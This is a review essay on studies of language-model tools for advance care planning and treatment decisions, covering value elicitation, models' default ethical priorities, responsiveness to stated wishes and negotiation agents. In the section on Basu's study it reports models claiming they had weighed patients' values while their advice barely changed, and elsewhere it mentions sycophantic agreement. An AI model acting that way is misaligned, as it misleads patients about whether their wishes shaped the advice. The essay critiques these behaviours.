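A longer conversation can include some of what good clinicians do. In *PreCare*, Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025) began by shadowing three advance care planning teams at a hospital in Taiwan, each made up of a doctor, a nurse and a social worker. A researcher sat in on five group consultations with 18 patients in total, then interviewed six of the staff.

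A social worker recalled someone who said nothing during the consultation and chose every treatment. The relatives were shocked, kept asking questions and found that the person wanted to die with dignity, so the form had to be signed again. A system that accepted the first answer would have recorded the opposite of the person's wishes. The social workers were also careful with people who had recently lost a relative and were in a hurry to sign. They first asked about that experience, so that the patient could see where the wish came from.

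The teams explained treatments one at a time and stopped for questions after each, because patients who are asked for questions only at the end often can't say what they haven't understood. Many think a feeding tube through the nose is routine and don't know how uncomfortable it is. The teams also went through the consequences before anyone signed, because some people with little money ask for every treatment without considering who would pay for years of care if they never regained consciousness.

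Planning websites do little of this. Hsu and colleagues had 14 people try a site modelled on existing ones. One participant, who had typed that quality of life mattered more than length of life, pointed out that the site would not flag the conflict if they then chose aggressive resuscitation.

PreCare adds three assistants to such a website, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

- The first interviews the user about their values, one question at a time. After a tester complained that it seldom followed up, the designers had the software score each answer and ask for more when the score was low.
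- The second answers questions about treatments from material that doctors have checked. It also displays common questions, for people who don't know what to ask.
- The third goes through the likely consequences of each choice, including costs and the work that would fall to carers, before the user decides.

In the first study, 12 people used the site alone for an average of 40 minutes and rated its usability 80.6 out of 100, compared with an average of 68.2 for websites. In the second study, 12 people aged 26 to 73 used the site with and without the assistants. They typed four times as much with the assistants (358 words against 88), and 11 of the 12 preferred that version.

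Hsu and colleagues conclude that the assistants significantly improved knowledge, exploration of values and confidence in the decision. Their evidence is participants' ratings of which version did better, and the study did not test what participants knew. Each person also made the decision twice, so what they learned the first time could have affected the second. The difference in word count is more convincing, because people told the assistants much more than they entered in an empty text box.

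Some individual reactions are more revealing than the averages. One participant learned from the common questions that cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart, fails more often than it works. This person refused all treatments and would otherwise probably have accepted them all. Another felt less confident after using the assistants, having realised how little they understood. On a confidence scale, this is a failure, though it may have saved this person from a decision they would have regretted. A third found that chatting created an urge to reply quickly and left less time to think. That is a drawback in a tool meant to encourage reflection, and a plain form doesn't have it.

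### An agent that decides for you

Unlike PreCare, which leaves the decision to the user, the agent that Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) tested in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* offers its own decision, as a surrogate would have to. In workshops in Singapore, 15 people aged 40 or over "trained" the program, called ACPAgent, to speak for them by choosing the activities and goals of care that mattered most to them and rating how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life.

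Participants then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives arguing at the bedside. In each, they first decided whether they would want CPR, then read the agent's recommendation and reasons and said whether they agreed. The training was simulated. The software added each participant's latest answers to GPT-4o's instructions but did not change the model.

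Sim and colleagues report that participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). In 56 of them, or 75% of all decisions, the agent's recommendation matched what the person had chosen. In the other nine, the agent recommended the opposite, and the person agreed after reading its reasons. NUS Medicine also gives a figure of 86.7% for its "patient co-pilot", and two of the study's researchers work at that university, so it may be the same result.

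Even 75% agreement is hard to interpret without a baseline. A program that recommended CPR to everyone in the first two scenarios and to no one in the other three would have matched 53 of the 75 decisions, or 71%, without any information about the participants. That rule was chosen with the results already known, but the agent did only slightly better despite having each person's goals and trade-offs. The study therefore gives little reason to think that the agent had learned what made one participant different from another.

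It is more informative about what people would want from such an agent. One woman said it gave her "words that describe what I'm feeling". A man complained that it was "very agreeable" and wished it had challenged him. Several participants found a yes-or-no choice too crude because their answer was yes under some conditions. Some wanted only help thinking, or a way to start a difficult conversation with elderly parents. Others wanted an advocate to defend their wishes against their family. One man's mother had asked for a quiet death, and in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing. Another participant said trust would depend on who owned the bot and what conflicts of interest the owner had.

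### Larger trials have asked other questions

Researchers have run randomised trials of chatbots with cancer and surgical patients, but the published results are mostly about outcomes other than patients' values. *Implementation of AI in oncology* describes a trial of 112 men in which those who used PROSCA, a chatbot about prostate cancer, had fewer unmet information needs. *Effect of a ChatGPT-based digital counseling intervention on anxiety and depression* (2025) concerns distress in people with cancer. A 2026 trial reported by The ASCO Post looked at anxiety before prostate cancer surgery and at clinicians' workload. The trial in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* had patients talk to a language model before seeing a specialist, and measured consultation length, care coordination and ease of communication. These outcomes matter to patients, but a patient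 can benefit in all these ways and still have a treatment plan that doesn't suit her.

A few projects come closer. *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2026) measures what patients want, but after they receive advice rather than after a conversation about values. *Messaging and Chatbot-Assisted Nursing Consultation (ChatACP) to Empower Family Members* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) is the plan for a pilot in Hong Kong with nursing home residents' families, who often make these decisions for their parents.

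In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis* (Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues, 2026), three specialists rated a language model's treatment recommendations for ten real, anonymised cases of childhood arthritis. The model acknowledged the patient's preferences acceptably in 97% of ratings, but its factual consistency was acceptable in only 60%. In some cases it suggested returning to a drug alone when the patient had previously needed it in combination with another. The specialists' own treatment choices matched one another's in at most one case in ten, so there was no agreed answer to compare the model with. The 34 participants who gave their views on the tool mostly saw it as a way to prepare for an appointment, and about half answered "maybe" when asked if it would help them choose a medicine.

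### What decisional conflict measures

Trials that look at the decision itself often use the Decisional Conflict Scale, which has 16 questions about whether people feel informed, supported, certain, clear about their values and satisfied with how they decided. *Decision-Making in Refractory Overactive Bladder* explains the scoring, which runs from 0 to 100. People who score below 25 are usually ready to act on their decision, and those who score above 37.5 tend to put it off or feel unsure.

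The scale has produced one promising result for a chatbot. *Development and feasibility testing of a conversational chatbot supporting genetic education* reports a randomised pilot in which people considering a test for inherited cancer risk scored 33 with the chatbot and 53 with usual care, though the pilot was too small to be conclusive. But scores can also fall sharply without a new tool. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, scores fell from about 57 to 10 among patients who had ordinary counselling, and from about 43 to 9 among those who also got a decision aid. After adjustment, the aid made no difference.

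The scale's deeper limitation is that it measures how people feel about their decision, so the silent patient in Taiwan might have scored very well on the day of signing. Some trials of decision aids use a more demanding standard, which requires an informed choice that matches the patient's values. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* adds that the treatment must be medically suitable for the patient.

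### From the conversation to the care

The studies of ED GOAL-AI and PreCare did not measure whether the record of a values conversation was accurate, whether clinicians used it, or whether the patient's care changed where it would otherwise have gone against her wishes. All three are necessary for the conversation to benefit her.

Researchers could check the record at fairly low cost. The system could show patients its summary and count their corrections. A few days later, a trained interviewer who hadn't seen the summary could talk to the same patients, and the researchers could compare the two accounts. Some differences would come from patients changing their minds, so a second group should talk to two human interviewers to show how much disagreement is normal.

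Getting clinicians to use the record is harder. In *Evaluation of a Novel Goals-of-Care Discussion Priming Tool (MyCare)*, 25 seriously ill people in hospital filled in an online tool about their goals, and the researchers sent the answers to the patients' doctors. Nineteen patients said the tool helped them work out what mattered most to them, but doctors may not read the answers they are sent. The nurse-led trial used a better measure by checking whether patients' own clinicians later wrote down the patients' values.

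Studies of conversations led by people show that researchers can track the effects on treatment. In *Effect of a multi-component palliative care intervention on goals of care discussions*, 46 of 60 conversations in an emergency department led to a change such as a new resuscitation order, a different care plan or a move to hospice. The study does not show that patients preferred the new plans. ecancer reports on a four-year trial of a programme that trained cancer clinicians to hold serious illness conversations. The programme halved the share of patients with moderate to severe anxiety and depression, but the trial could not show that care fitted patients' goals any better.

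The most encouraging result comes from Volandes, Bohossian and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Emergency Department-Initiated Video-Enhanced Advance Care Planning on Documentation*. They randomly assigned 598 emergency patients to usual care or to a video about advance care planning, a conversation and an automatic alert to their clinicians. Within three months, 46% of the video group had their wishes on record, compared with 31% of the usual-care group. The researchers also scored how closely care had matched the goals of the 94 patients who died, and the median was 10 out of 10 in the video group and 7 in the usual-care group.

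Only a small share of the patients in the trial died. Better record-keeping could also explain some of the gap, because it is easier to show that care matched someone's goals when those goals are on record. The design would work well for testing software. Half the patients could have the conversation with a person and half with a dialogue system, with the same video and alert for everyone.

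## Whether stated values change a model's advice

A system can record a patient's values accurately and still give the advice it would have given without them. The trials of ED GOAL-AI and PreCare could not detect this, because both systems leave the decision to people. Researchers test for it by giving language models written cases and examining how the recommendations relate to what the patient in each case wants.

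A model's **default values** are the priorities its advice reflects when the patient has stated none. Its **responsiveness** is how much the advice changes when she states some. **Value concordance** is how well the advice fits her own values, and it can be high even if the model gives every patient the same advice. For example, if the weights that patients with the slow-growing tumour put on length of life were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that recommended surveillance to all of them would match the values of five in six. A model that recommended surgery to anyone who mentioned wanting a long life would be very responsive, but its advice would often not fit the patient's values.

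### The priorities a model starts with

*Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes a 14-year-old boy who is fairly short for his age. His growth hormone level is borderline, he has no known mutation that affects height, and his bones are as mature as a 15-year-old's. Two years of daily hormone injections carry rare risks and might add little or nothing to his adult height. The boy might think even two centimetres would make the treatment worthwhile, while his doctor, his parents, the insurer and the drug's manufacturer could each see the choice differently.

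A language model will still have a default recommendation for the patient. This default comes partly from the model's training text and partly from people the developer hired to write and rank answers. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to do this for InstructGPT, one of its early models.

Yu and colleagues also had GPT-4 write letters about the boy from three points of view. As his doctor, it urged the insurer to approve treatment as soon as possible; as the insurer, it refused; and as his parents, it told him that his height didn't define him. It used his bone age to argue in the doctor's letter that time was running out and in the insurer's letter that he was growing normally.

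This example is vivid, but it is limited evidence that a model responds to a patient's stated values, because the instructions largely determined the conclusions. The researchers told GPT-4 to request approval in one letter and to discourage the boy in another. The letters show that the model could argue for either side, but not what it would recommend to a boy who explained how much his height mattered to him. Yu and colleagues call this "tunability" desirable, but an insurer can use it as easily as a patient can.

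Defaults can also depend on who seems to be speaking. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compares ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a team of specialists on unruptured brain aneurysms, where the choice is between intervening and watching. ChatGPT recommended intervention significantly more often than the team did, whichever way the researchers presented the case. Gemini leaned the same way when the case was written in the third person, but not when it was in the patient's voice. Claude showed no significant lean. The specialists have their own attitude to risk, so differing from them isn't necessarily a mistake. Gemini's results suggest that a default measured with one style of prompt may not hold for another.

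### Inferring priorities from choices

Asking a model what it values is a poor way to find out, since its choices may not match its answer. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, infer priorities from decisions instead. Their test, VALUEPRISM, has 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. It uses four values that are standard in medical ethics:

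- **autonomy**, letting patients decide about their own care
- **beneficence**, doing what is best for the patient's health and well-being
- **nonmaleficence**, not doing harm that one could have predicted
- **justice**, sharing benefits and burdens fairly

GPT-5.2 drafted the cases, and doctors reviewed 110 of them and rejected 60. For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promotes a value (+1), violates it (−1) or does neither (0). Subtracting the second option's score from the first option's gives a difference, Δ, for each value. They then fitted this formula to each decision-maker's choices:

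log(p / (1 − p)) = a × ΔA + b × ΔB + n × ΔN + j × ΔJ

Here p is how often the decision-maker picks the first option, and a, b, n and j are the weights on the four values.

One case asks whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will or to discharge them. Holding the patient promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice. Suppose that discharge does exactly the reverse. The differences are then +2 for beneficence and nonmaleficence and −2 for autonomy and justice:

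log(p / (1 − p)) = 2 × (b + n − a − j)

Someone who usually chooses to hold the patient in such cases must give beneficence and nonmaleficence more combined weight (b + n) than autonomy and justice (a + j). Separating the four weights takes more than one case, and 50 cases with different patterns are enough.

Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100%. For autonomy:

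share = e^(a/0.262) / (e^(a/0.262) + e^(b/0.262) + e^(n/0.262) + e^(j/0.262))

They chose 0.262 because it best recovered the priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers whose true priorities they knew. They tested 12 models in January 2026 and compared them with 25 American physicians. In July they added GPT-5.6 Sol. These are some of the results:

| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
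|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 physicians, pooled | 43.7% | 28.6% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.2% | 35.5% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 28.6% | 15.8% | 11.1% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.5% | 21.8% | 52.6% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.1% | 67.6% | 12.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.0% | 68.7% | 13.3% | 5.9% |

The shares make the differences look larger than they are. GPT-5.2's share for beneficence is 11 times its share for autonomy. But a one-step gain on beneficence multiplies the odds that GPT-5.2 picks an option by a factor only 1.9 times as large as a one-step gain on autonomy does.

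Worked backwards from the shares, the formula predicts that GPT-5.2 would hold the psychiatric patient about 76% of the time and the physicians about 46%. In practice, models rarely split their answers like this. Chandak and colleagues asked each model about each case ten times, with settings that allow its replies to vary. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Something besides the four weights must therefore determine many individual answers, so the weights are best read as a general tendency.

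The physicians disagreed much more. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option won more than 70% of their votes. The models were at least as consistent on these cases as on others. When the researchers stopped telling ten of the models that they had to choose, about 99% of replies still recommended one of the options.

The models' written explanations were more balanced than this suggests. On average, a reply mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides equally, before favoring one side. A patient reading such a reply could easily think the decision was close, even though the model would have reached the same conclusion nearly every time.

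### Are the models within the range of physicians?

Chandak and colleagues report that eight of the original 12 models fell within the range of distances from the pooled physicians that covers 95% of individual physicians. GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro fell outside that range. GPT-5.6 Sol falls just inside it.

This result is less reassuring than it sounds because the measure captures distance but not direction. All 12 models put less weight on autonomy than the pooled physicians did, and six put less weight on it than any of the 25 individual physicians. This matters especially because every case states what the patient or surrogate wants, so a model that puts little weight on autonomy more readily recommends overriding that wish.

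The physicians' range is also uncertain because each physician answered each case only once, which probably makes physicians look more varied than they are. A different statistical method that partly accounts for this puts eight of the models outside the range with a probability above 85%. It also raises the physicians' estimated weight on autonomy to 55.8%.

The ranking of values within each model is even less reliable. When eight doctors scored the options again without seeing the original scores, pairs of doctors agreed only 59% of the time. The new scores changed the top value for half of the 12 models. They had much less effect on which models were closest to the physicians and which were furthest away.

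The physicians were unpaid volunteers, mostly recruited through academic hospitals, who gave about an hour of their time. They may care more about ethics than most doctors do. OpenAI partly funded the research.

### The same priorities for millions of patients

Patients can change doctors or ask for a second opinion, but Chandak and colleagues worry about one model becoming the usual source of advice. Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 on a case. If a million patients each saw a physician at random, about 450,000 would get the less popular recommendation. If they all asked the same model, nearly all would get the same recommendation.

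But recommendations should vary with what patients want rather than with which doctor they see. Women with breast cancer in Rapid City and Elyria had different operations largely because they had different surgeons, and they didn't benefit from this. A model that copied the physicians by randomly recommending one option 55% of the time would be no improvement either. A model that gives everyone the same advice also fails to respond to what patients want, even if its priorities are sensible. However, a consistent tendency is easier to measure and correct.

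As a group, the 12 models had priorities about as varied as the physicians', but their recommendations were more alike. Any two models agreed on between 60% and 92% of cases, while any two physicians agreed on between 38% and 82%. Getting a second opinion from another chatbot takes a minute and may cost nothing, but it is therefore less likely to produce a different recommendation than asking a second physician. The patient also has no reason to ask again unless she realises that the first answer depended on a value judgement.

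A hospital could consult several models at once and show where they disagree. Chandak and colleagues point out that someone would have to choose the models and decide how to count their votes, and that these choices also reflect values.

### When the patient wants something else

The most direct evidence on responsiveness in the VALUEPRISM study is in an appendix. The researchers took the phrases in each case that carry a value and reversed them, so that a patient who had preferred treatment A might now prefer treatment B. They did this with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro:

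| Change to the case | Recommendations that differed from the model's usual one |
|---|---|
| None, same case again | 3% |
| Reworded, same meaning | Under 9% |
| Value reversed | 23% |

Chandak and colleagues conclude that the models respond to values and not just to wording. The figures support this, but about three-quarters of recommendations stayed the same after a reversal.

The models changed their recommendations in only 23% of the reversed cases, but that doesn't mean they ignored the other patients. Some of the reversed phrases concerned harm or fairness rather than the patient's wishes, and a wish can change without outweighing everything else in the case. A comparison with physicians would help, but they answered only the original versions. The models' 23% would look poor if physicians changed their recommendations in 60% of the reversed cases, but normal if they did so in 25%.

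Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, tested stated wishes more directly. The study used two cases drawn from the notes of health workers who serve patients on Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people on low incomes. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no regular doctor. The other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Basu added one sentence from the patient, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life", or a note that the patient had stated no preferences. There were 13 versions of each case, made up of this control and two opposite statements on each of six subjects:

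- making the decision oneself
- quality or length of life
- risk
- the burden of treatment
- cost
- natural or conventional treatment

Each model recommended a treatment and rated how aggressive its own recommendation was, from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). Basu turned the change in this rating into an index:

index = |rating with the statement − rating without it| / 4

The 4 is the maximum number of points a rating can move. For eight of the 12 statements, Basu also predicted which way the rating should move.

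| Model | Rating with no stated values | Average change in points | Index | Moved as predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 0.27 | 8 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.18 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 5 of 8 |

Basu describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum possible, but the study's own index of 0.13 to 0.27 means 13% to 27%. Basu probably divided by four a second time, which gives 3% to 7%. The averages also include four statements, about who decides and about the burden of treatment, that Basu did not expect to affect aggressiveness. Without them, the average change is about 0.7 to 1.2 points.

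#### Acknowledging values without acting on them

All four models reported every time that they had acknowledged the patient's values, but their ratings changed only modestly. Basu warns that people may be reassured by a model's statement that it has considered what they want, while its advice stays much the same.

The warning is sensible, but the 100% figure is weak support for it. The models "acknowledged" values by filling in a true-or-false field after being instructed to integrate any stated preferences into their reasoning, so almost any model would have answered "true". Stronger support comes from GPT-5.2, whose rating did not change when the patient said that cost was no concern, even though its output indicated every time that the patient's values had influenced the recommendation.

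In the arthritis study by Barbaric and colleagues, specialists were mostly satisfied with how the model acknowledged patients' preferences, but rated the suitability of its recommended treatments lower.

#### Trying to prompt the problem away

Basu tried six changes to the prompt with GPT-5.2, using only the patient with chest discomfort. One change had the model list the patient's values and explain how each affected the decision before making a recommendation. This lowered the index slightly, from 0.167 to 0.146. Across all 12 statements, the ratings moved by a total of seven points instead of eight, and only two of the 13 ratings differed from those under the original prompt. There is no sign that listing values helps, and the difference is too small to show that it does harm.

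Two other prompts looked more promising. One had the model score each treatment on several criteria, and the other had it state its own default priorities first. Each raised the total from eight points to 11 and the number of changes in the predicted direction from four to five out of eight, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

Another prompt had a second model check the recommendation against the patient's values. This unsurprisingly made no difference, because Basu recorded the checker's suggestions but did not use them to revise the advice. The idea is still reasonable, but nobody has properly tested it here.

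*VISPA* (2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, to write drafts that favour different values. The draft that best matches the requested value then guides the final answer. Tests on health questions measure whether the answer reflects that value, but a treatment recommendation also has to change by the right amount, which is harder to test.

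### How large a change would be right?

Basu treats a larger change in a model's rating as a sign of greater sensitivity, but how much the rating should change depends on where it starts. Suppose that care rated 2 suits a patient who puts quality of life first. Claude and Gemini start at 2, so their ratings should not change, while GPT-5.2 starts at 3.5 and should come down by 1.5. If Claude and Gemini correctly stayed at 2, they would score zero on the index and fail the measure of direction, which requires the rating to fall.

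The results fit this explanation. When the patient put quality of life first, Claude's rating moved by half a point and Gemini's did not move. When the patient wanted to live as long as possible, both moved by two points. GPT-5.2's rating, which started higher, moved more for quality of life (one point) than for length of life (half a point). When a model seems to ignore a value, the reason may partly be that its rating had little room to move.

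Some advice should not change with a patient's values. A person with chest discomfort may need tests for a heart attack whatever they think of natural remedies. In other cases a small difference in values should reverse the recommendation. The woman with the tumour should have surveillance if her weight on length of life is 0.8. She should still have it if something she says lowers that weight to 0.5, but she should have surgery if it raises the weight to 0.9. A perfect adviser would keep its recommendation after most such statements and reverse it after a few, so its average change could be small.

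A model can also change its advice too much. A model that drops a sound recommendation because the patient sounded doubtful is being sycophantic, but it would score higher on Basu's index for doing so.

It would be better to decide in advance which recommendation fits each patient. Researchers could write pairs of cases that differ only in what the patient wants, and have clinicians and patients judge independently what the advice should be. The advice should change in some pairs and stay the same in others, such as those about a broken hip, and a model would need to get both kinds right. The score would then measure concordance, and a model that ignored what patients want would do badly on every pair in which the advice should change.

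Basu's study was a pilot and can't settle how responsive models are to stated values. It used two cases, ran each version once, and relied on the models' ratings of their own advice, which no clinician checked. A model could recommend a different treatment but give it the same rating, or recommend the same treatment but rate it differently. Basu plans a larger study with 20 to 30 cases, repeated runs and a panel of clinicians who don't know which model gave which advice.

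### Labels for a model's values

Basu ran the study partly to supply data for value labels on clinical AI. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI*, a 2026 paper led by Harvard's Isaac Kohane, proposed these "Values In the Model" labels, according to the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*. Kohane is also an author of the VALUEPRISM study and the article on growth hormone.

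The proposal's example of a 60-year-old man with lower back pain makes a good case for labels. A system set up by a hospital that earns money from each scan recommends an MRI to rule out rare but serious causes. A system tuned by an insurer recommends waiting and trying physical therapy. A doctor could defend either recommendation, so the man can't detect the financial motive by checking whether the advice is medically sound, but a label showing how each system handles many such cases could reveal it.

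The label would separate priorities about money and scarce resources from priorities about the individual patient, such as how to weigh quality of life against length of life. The developer would supply some of this information, and the rest would come from test cases.

A single label may not describe a model in every setting. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2's default rating was 4 for the patient with chest discomfort and 3 for the patient with cancer. The study had only one case in each field, so the difference could reflect the particular patients, but it is a reason to test each field separately.

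In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. Every model favoured justice over the other three values, a very different pattern from VALUEPRISM's. The models usually interpreted justice as equal shares for everyone, rather than more for those in greatest need. This could hurt people with rare diseases, who may need unusually expensive care.

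The models' priorities also varied with who was making the decision. They favoured justice when a committee was deciding, but moved towards beneficence when clinicians were deciding and towards autonomy when patients were. A committee was the decision-maker in about 60% of the dilemmas that named one, which may explain part of the overall lean towards justice. Zhao and colleagues call this variation by decision-maker an authority bias. Some of it may be reasonable, since committees often have to share out scarce resources and their cases may also differ from others in further ways. But a label based on these dilemmas would describe the same model very differently from one based on VALUEPRISM.

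Labels would also need frequent updates. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share for autonomy roughly doubled, the share for justice fell by more than half, and the usual recommendation changed in six of the 50 cases. Hospitals and insurers often add their own instructions to a model. A label for the model alone could therefore mislead people about the product they are using, so testers should examine the product with those instructions included.

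A patient who tells the system what she wants should care more about whether its advice will follow her wishes than about its default recommendation. A label could report both, and a model that adapts well to patients' wishes might be a better choice, even with an unusual default, than one with a typical default that barely adapts.

According to Harvard Medical School, Kohane's Human Values Project is testing whether models match the decisions of people in different communities, including rural India and Chinese and American cities, and whether developers can adjust the models to fit each community. Such adjustments could correct a default that suits patients in Boston better than those in an Indian village. They would not help a villager who disagrees with the neighbours unless the model also responds to what that villager says.

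According to Basu, the proposal concluded that no existing organisation combines the expertise in AI, medicine and ethics needed to run the tests. Developers will also have a reason to train their models to do well on any published cases, even if the improvement does not carry over to real patients. Testers can replace the cases regularly, but this will make labels from different years harder to compare.

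## Negotiating a treatment plan

Even a model whose advice closely follows a patient's values will sometimes recommend a treatment she won't accept, or get a request that no doctor should grant. Asking more about her values may not resolve the disagreement, and then something else has to change, such as the plan, the goal or her view of the options.

Negotiation is an exchange in which patient and adviser may each revise goals, options or terms until both can accept a plan. Triberti, Durosini and Pravettoni (2020), in *A “Third Wheel” Effect in Health Decision Making Involving Artificial Entities*, count it as part of shared decision-making. The same conversation usually includes other activities that are easy to confuse with it:

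- **Elicitation** finds out what the patient wants, and changes nothing on offer.
- **Informing** gives the patient facts and leaves the conclusion to her.
- **Persuading** tries to bring the patient round to a plan that the adviser has already settled on.
- **Bargaining** trades concessions, so each side gives up something to get something else, and nobody has to change their mind about what is best.

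One way to tell negotiation from even gentle persuasion is to check whether the adviser was prepared to change anything. "Negotiation" also has a different use in AI research. In *Negotiative Alignment*, Doo, Shah and colleagues (2025) propose having clinicians grade and correct an AI's reports on chest X-rays, and patients take no part.

### What is open to negotiation

Patient and adviser can negotiate the goal of treatment, the order of the steps, the pace and how much burden is acceptable. The woman with the slow-growing tumour could start with surveillance and agree to surgery if the tumour reaches a certain size. The widower with failing kidneys could try dialysis at his daughter's house for a month and agree on a date to decide whether to continue. Trial periods like this suit people who are still forming their preferences, because they can experience some of life on a treatment instead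 of guessing what it would be like, but they don't work for irreversible operations.

Negotiation cannot change the evidence. If a drug prevents one stroke in every 50 patients, that figure stays the same even if a patient dislikes the drug. A patient also cannot negotiate for a treatment that no clinician may offer, such as one that is illegal or that would harm her with no prospect of benefit.

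A patient's right to refuse treatment isn't negotiable. An adviser can ask for the reason and explain the consequences, but shouldn't demand anything in return for respecting a refusal. The two sides have unequal powers, since a patient who is able to decide can turn down any treatment but can't oblige a doctor to provide one.

### A patient who refuses insulin

A hypothetical 58-year-old bus driver has type 2 diabetes. His HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over about three months, is 10.1%. His doctor wants it below 7% to protect his eyes, kidneys and nerves, and recommends daily insulin injections. He says he will never take insulin. The evening before his appointment, he talks to the clinic's dialogue system, which can propose only treatments his doctor has said she would consider for him.

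The system asks what worries him. His father lost a foot within a year of starting insulin, and a colleague on insulin once passed out at the depot. By the end of the conversation, both sides have moved:

| Who revises | From | To | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Insulin cost his father his foot | Years of high blood sugar probably did | People often start insulin late, when the damage has already begun |
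| Driver | No insulin, ever | Nothing that could make him pass out at the wheel | He doesn't mind needles |
| System | Daily insulin now | A weekly injection of semaglutide | On its own, it seldom causes low blood sugar |
| System | HbA1c below 7% | Below 8.5% after three months, then lower | Semaglutide may not get him to 7%, but he is willing to take it |
| Driver | No insulin while he drives a bus | A small dose, started during two weeks' leave, if he misses 8.5% | He can learn how his body reacts while he isn't driving |

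The system was informing the patient when it corrected his belief about his father's foot, and it was practising elicitation when it found that he feared fainting rather than needles. It began negotiating when it replaced insulin with semaglutide. Only rewording the case for insulin until he gave in would have been persuasion. Offering to stop mentioning his smoking if he took insulin would have been bargaining, and a bad bargain, because his smoking would still do just as much harm.

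Some things were not negotiable. The system did not tell him that 8.5% is as safe as 7%, and it warned him that he would need care the same day if he developed extreme thirst, vomiting or rapid weight loss, because insulin might then be the only safe treatment. His doctor also has to approve the plan, since she may find something in his record that rules out semaglutide.

If he had type 1 diabetes, he would have much less to discuss. His body would make almost no insulin, and he would die without injections. He could still negotiate over devices and timing, or refuse insulin, but an honest adviser could not present refusal as a treatment option.

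### Software that bargains

Computer scientists have also modelled this kind of decision as bargaining between programs. In *An opponent model for agent-based shared decision-making via a genetic algorithm* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2023), the doctor and the patient each have a software agent. The agents take turns proposing a plan, which sets a value for each of several issues, such as cost and risk. Each agent scores a plan by estimating how satisfied the person it represents would be on each issue and combining these in a weighted sum, like the one for surgery and surveillance.

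An agent accepts an offer that scores above its threshold, and lowers the threshold from round to round. How fast it does so depends on the time left, how far the other side has moved and how good its own last offer was.

Neither agent has access to the other side's preferences, so each estimates them with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. The algorithm starts with 100 random guesses and favours those that best fit the offers made so far. It combines these guesses, changes some at random and repeats the process up to 50 times. The agent also tracks concessions, on the assumption that people give way most readily on the issues they care least about.

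Lin and colleagues work through an example with five issues. The ranges are the values each person would be happiest with, and the weights are in brackets:

| Issue | Patient | Doctor | Agreed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost (thousand yuan) | 3.5–4 (0.2) | 5–7 (0.25) | 5.16 |
| Effectiveness (1–10) | 9–10 (0.1) | 7–8 (0.15) | 9 |
| Side effects | 5–10% (0.2) | 15–20% (0.3) | 15.8% |
| Risk | 2–5% (0.3) | 10–15% (0.2) | 10.8% |
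| Convenience (1–10) | 9–10 (0.2) | 7–8 (0.1) | 9 |

Satisfaction is 1 inside the preferred range and falls to 0 at the limit of what the person will accept. The patient's limit for risk is 15%, so a risk of 10.8% gives:

1 − ((10.8 − 5) / (15 − 5))² = 0.66

Adding up all five issues this way gives totals of 0.76 for the patient and 0.75 for the doctor. The agents reached this result in seven rounds.

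In simulations with five issues and a limit of 20 rounds, cooperative agents needed 7.5 rounds on average and reached a combined satisfaction of 1.31 out of 2. Agents that made concessions only because time was running out needed 13.6 rounds and reached 1.09. Competitive agents reached the highest satisfaction when they agreed (1.40), but they never agreed when the limit was ten rounds. The preferences came from a questionnaire in a hospital's children's department and from simulated data based on it. No doctor or patient used the agents to choose a treatment.

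### Are a doctor's preferences interests to trade?

The example is less fair than it looks, because the doctor is most satisfied with a treatment that costs more, works less well and carries more risk than the patient would like. If the agents found a plan with a risk of 5% instead of 10.8% and everything else the same, the patient's satisfaction would rise from 0.76 to 0.87, but the doctor's would fall from 0.75 to 0.55. The model would therefore rate the safer plan as a worse agreement. A treatment that cost 4,000 yuan, scored 10 for effectiveness and convenience, and had 10% side effects and 5% risk would satisfy the patient completely but give the doctor a satisfaction score of zero.

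Doctors don't want their patients to have riskier treatment. Their numbers make more sense as forecasts, because a doctor may well believe that no treatment is as cheap, safe and effective as the patient hopes. In that case, the doctor should tell the patient. A compromise between the patient's hope and the doctor's forecast may not describe any real treatment, because negotiating doesn't change how safe a drug is. Lin and colleagues leave doctor and patient to compare the agreed figures with real treatments afterwards. It would be better to negotiate over real treatments from the start.

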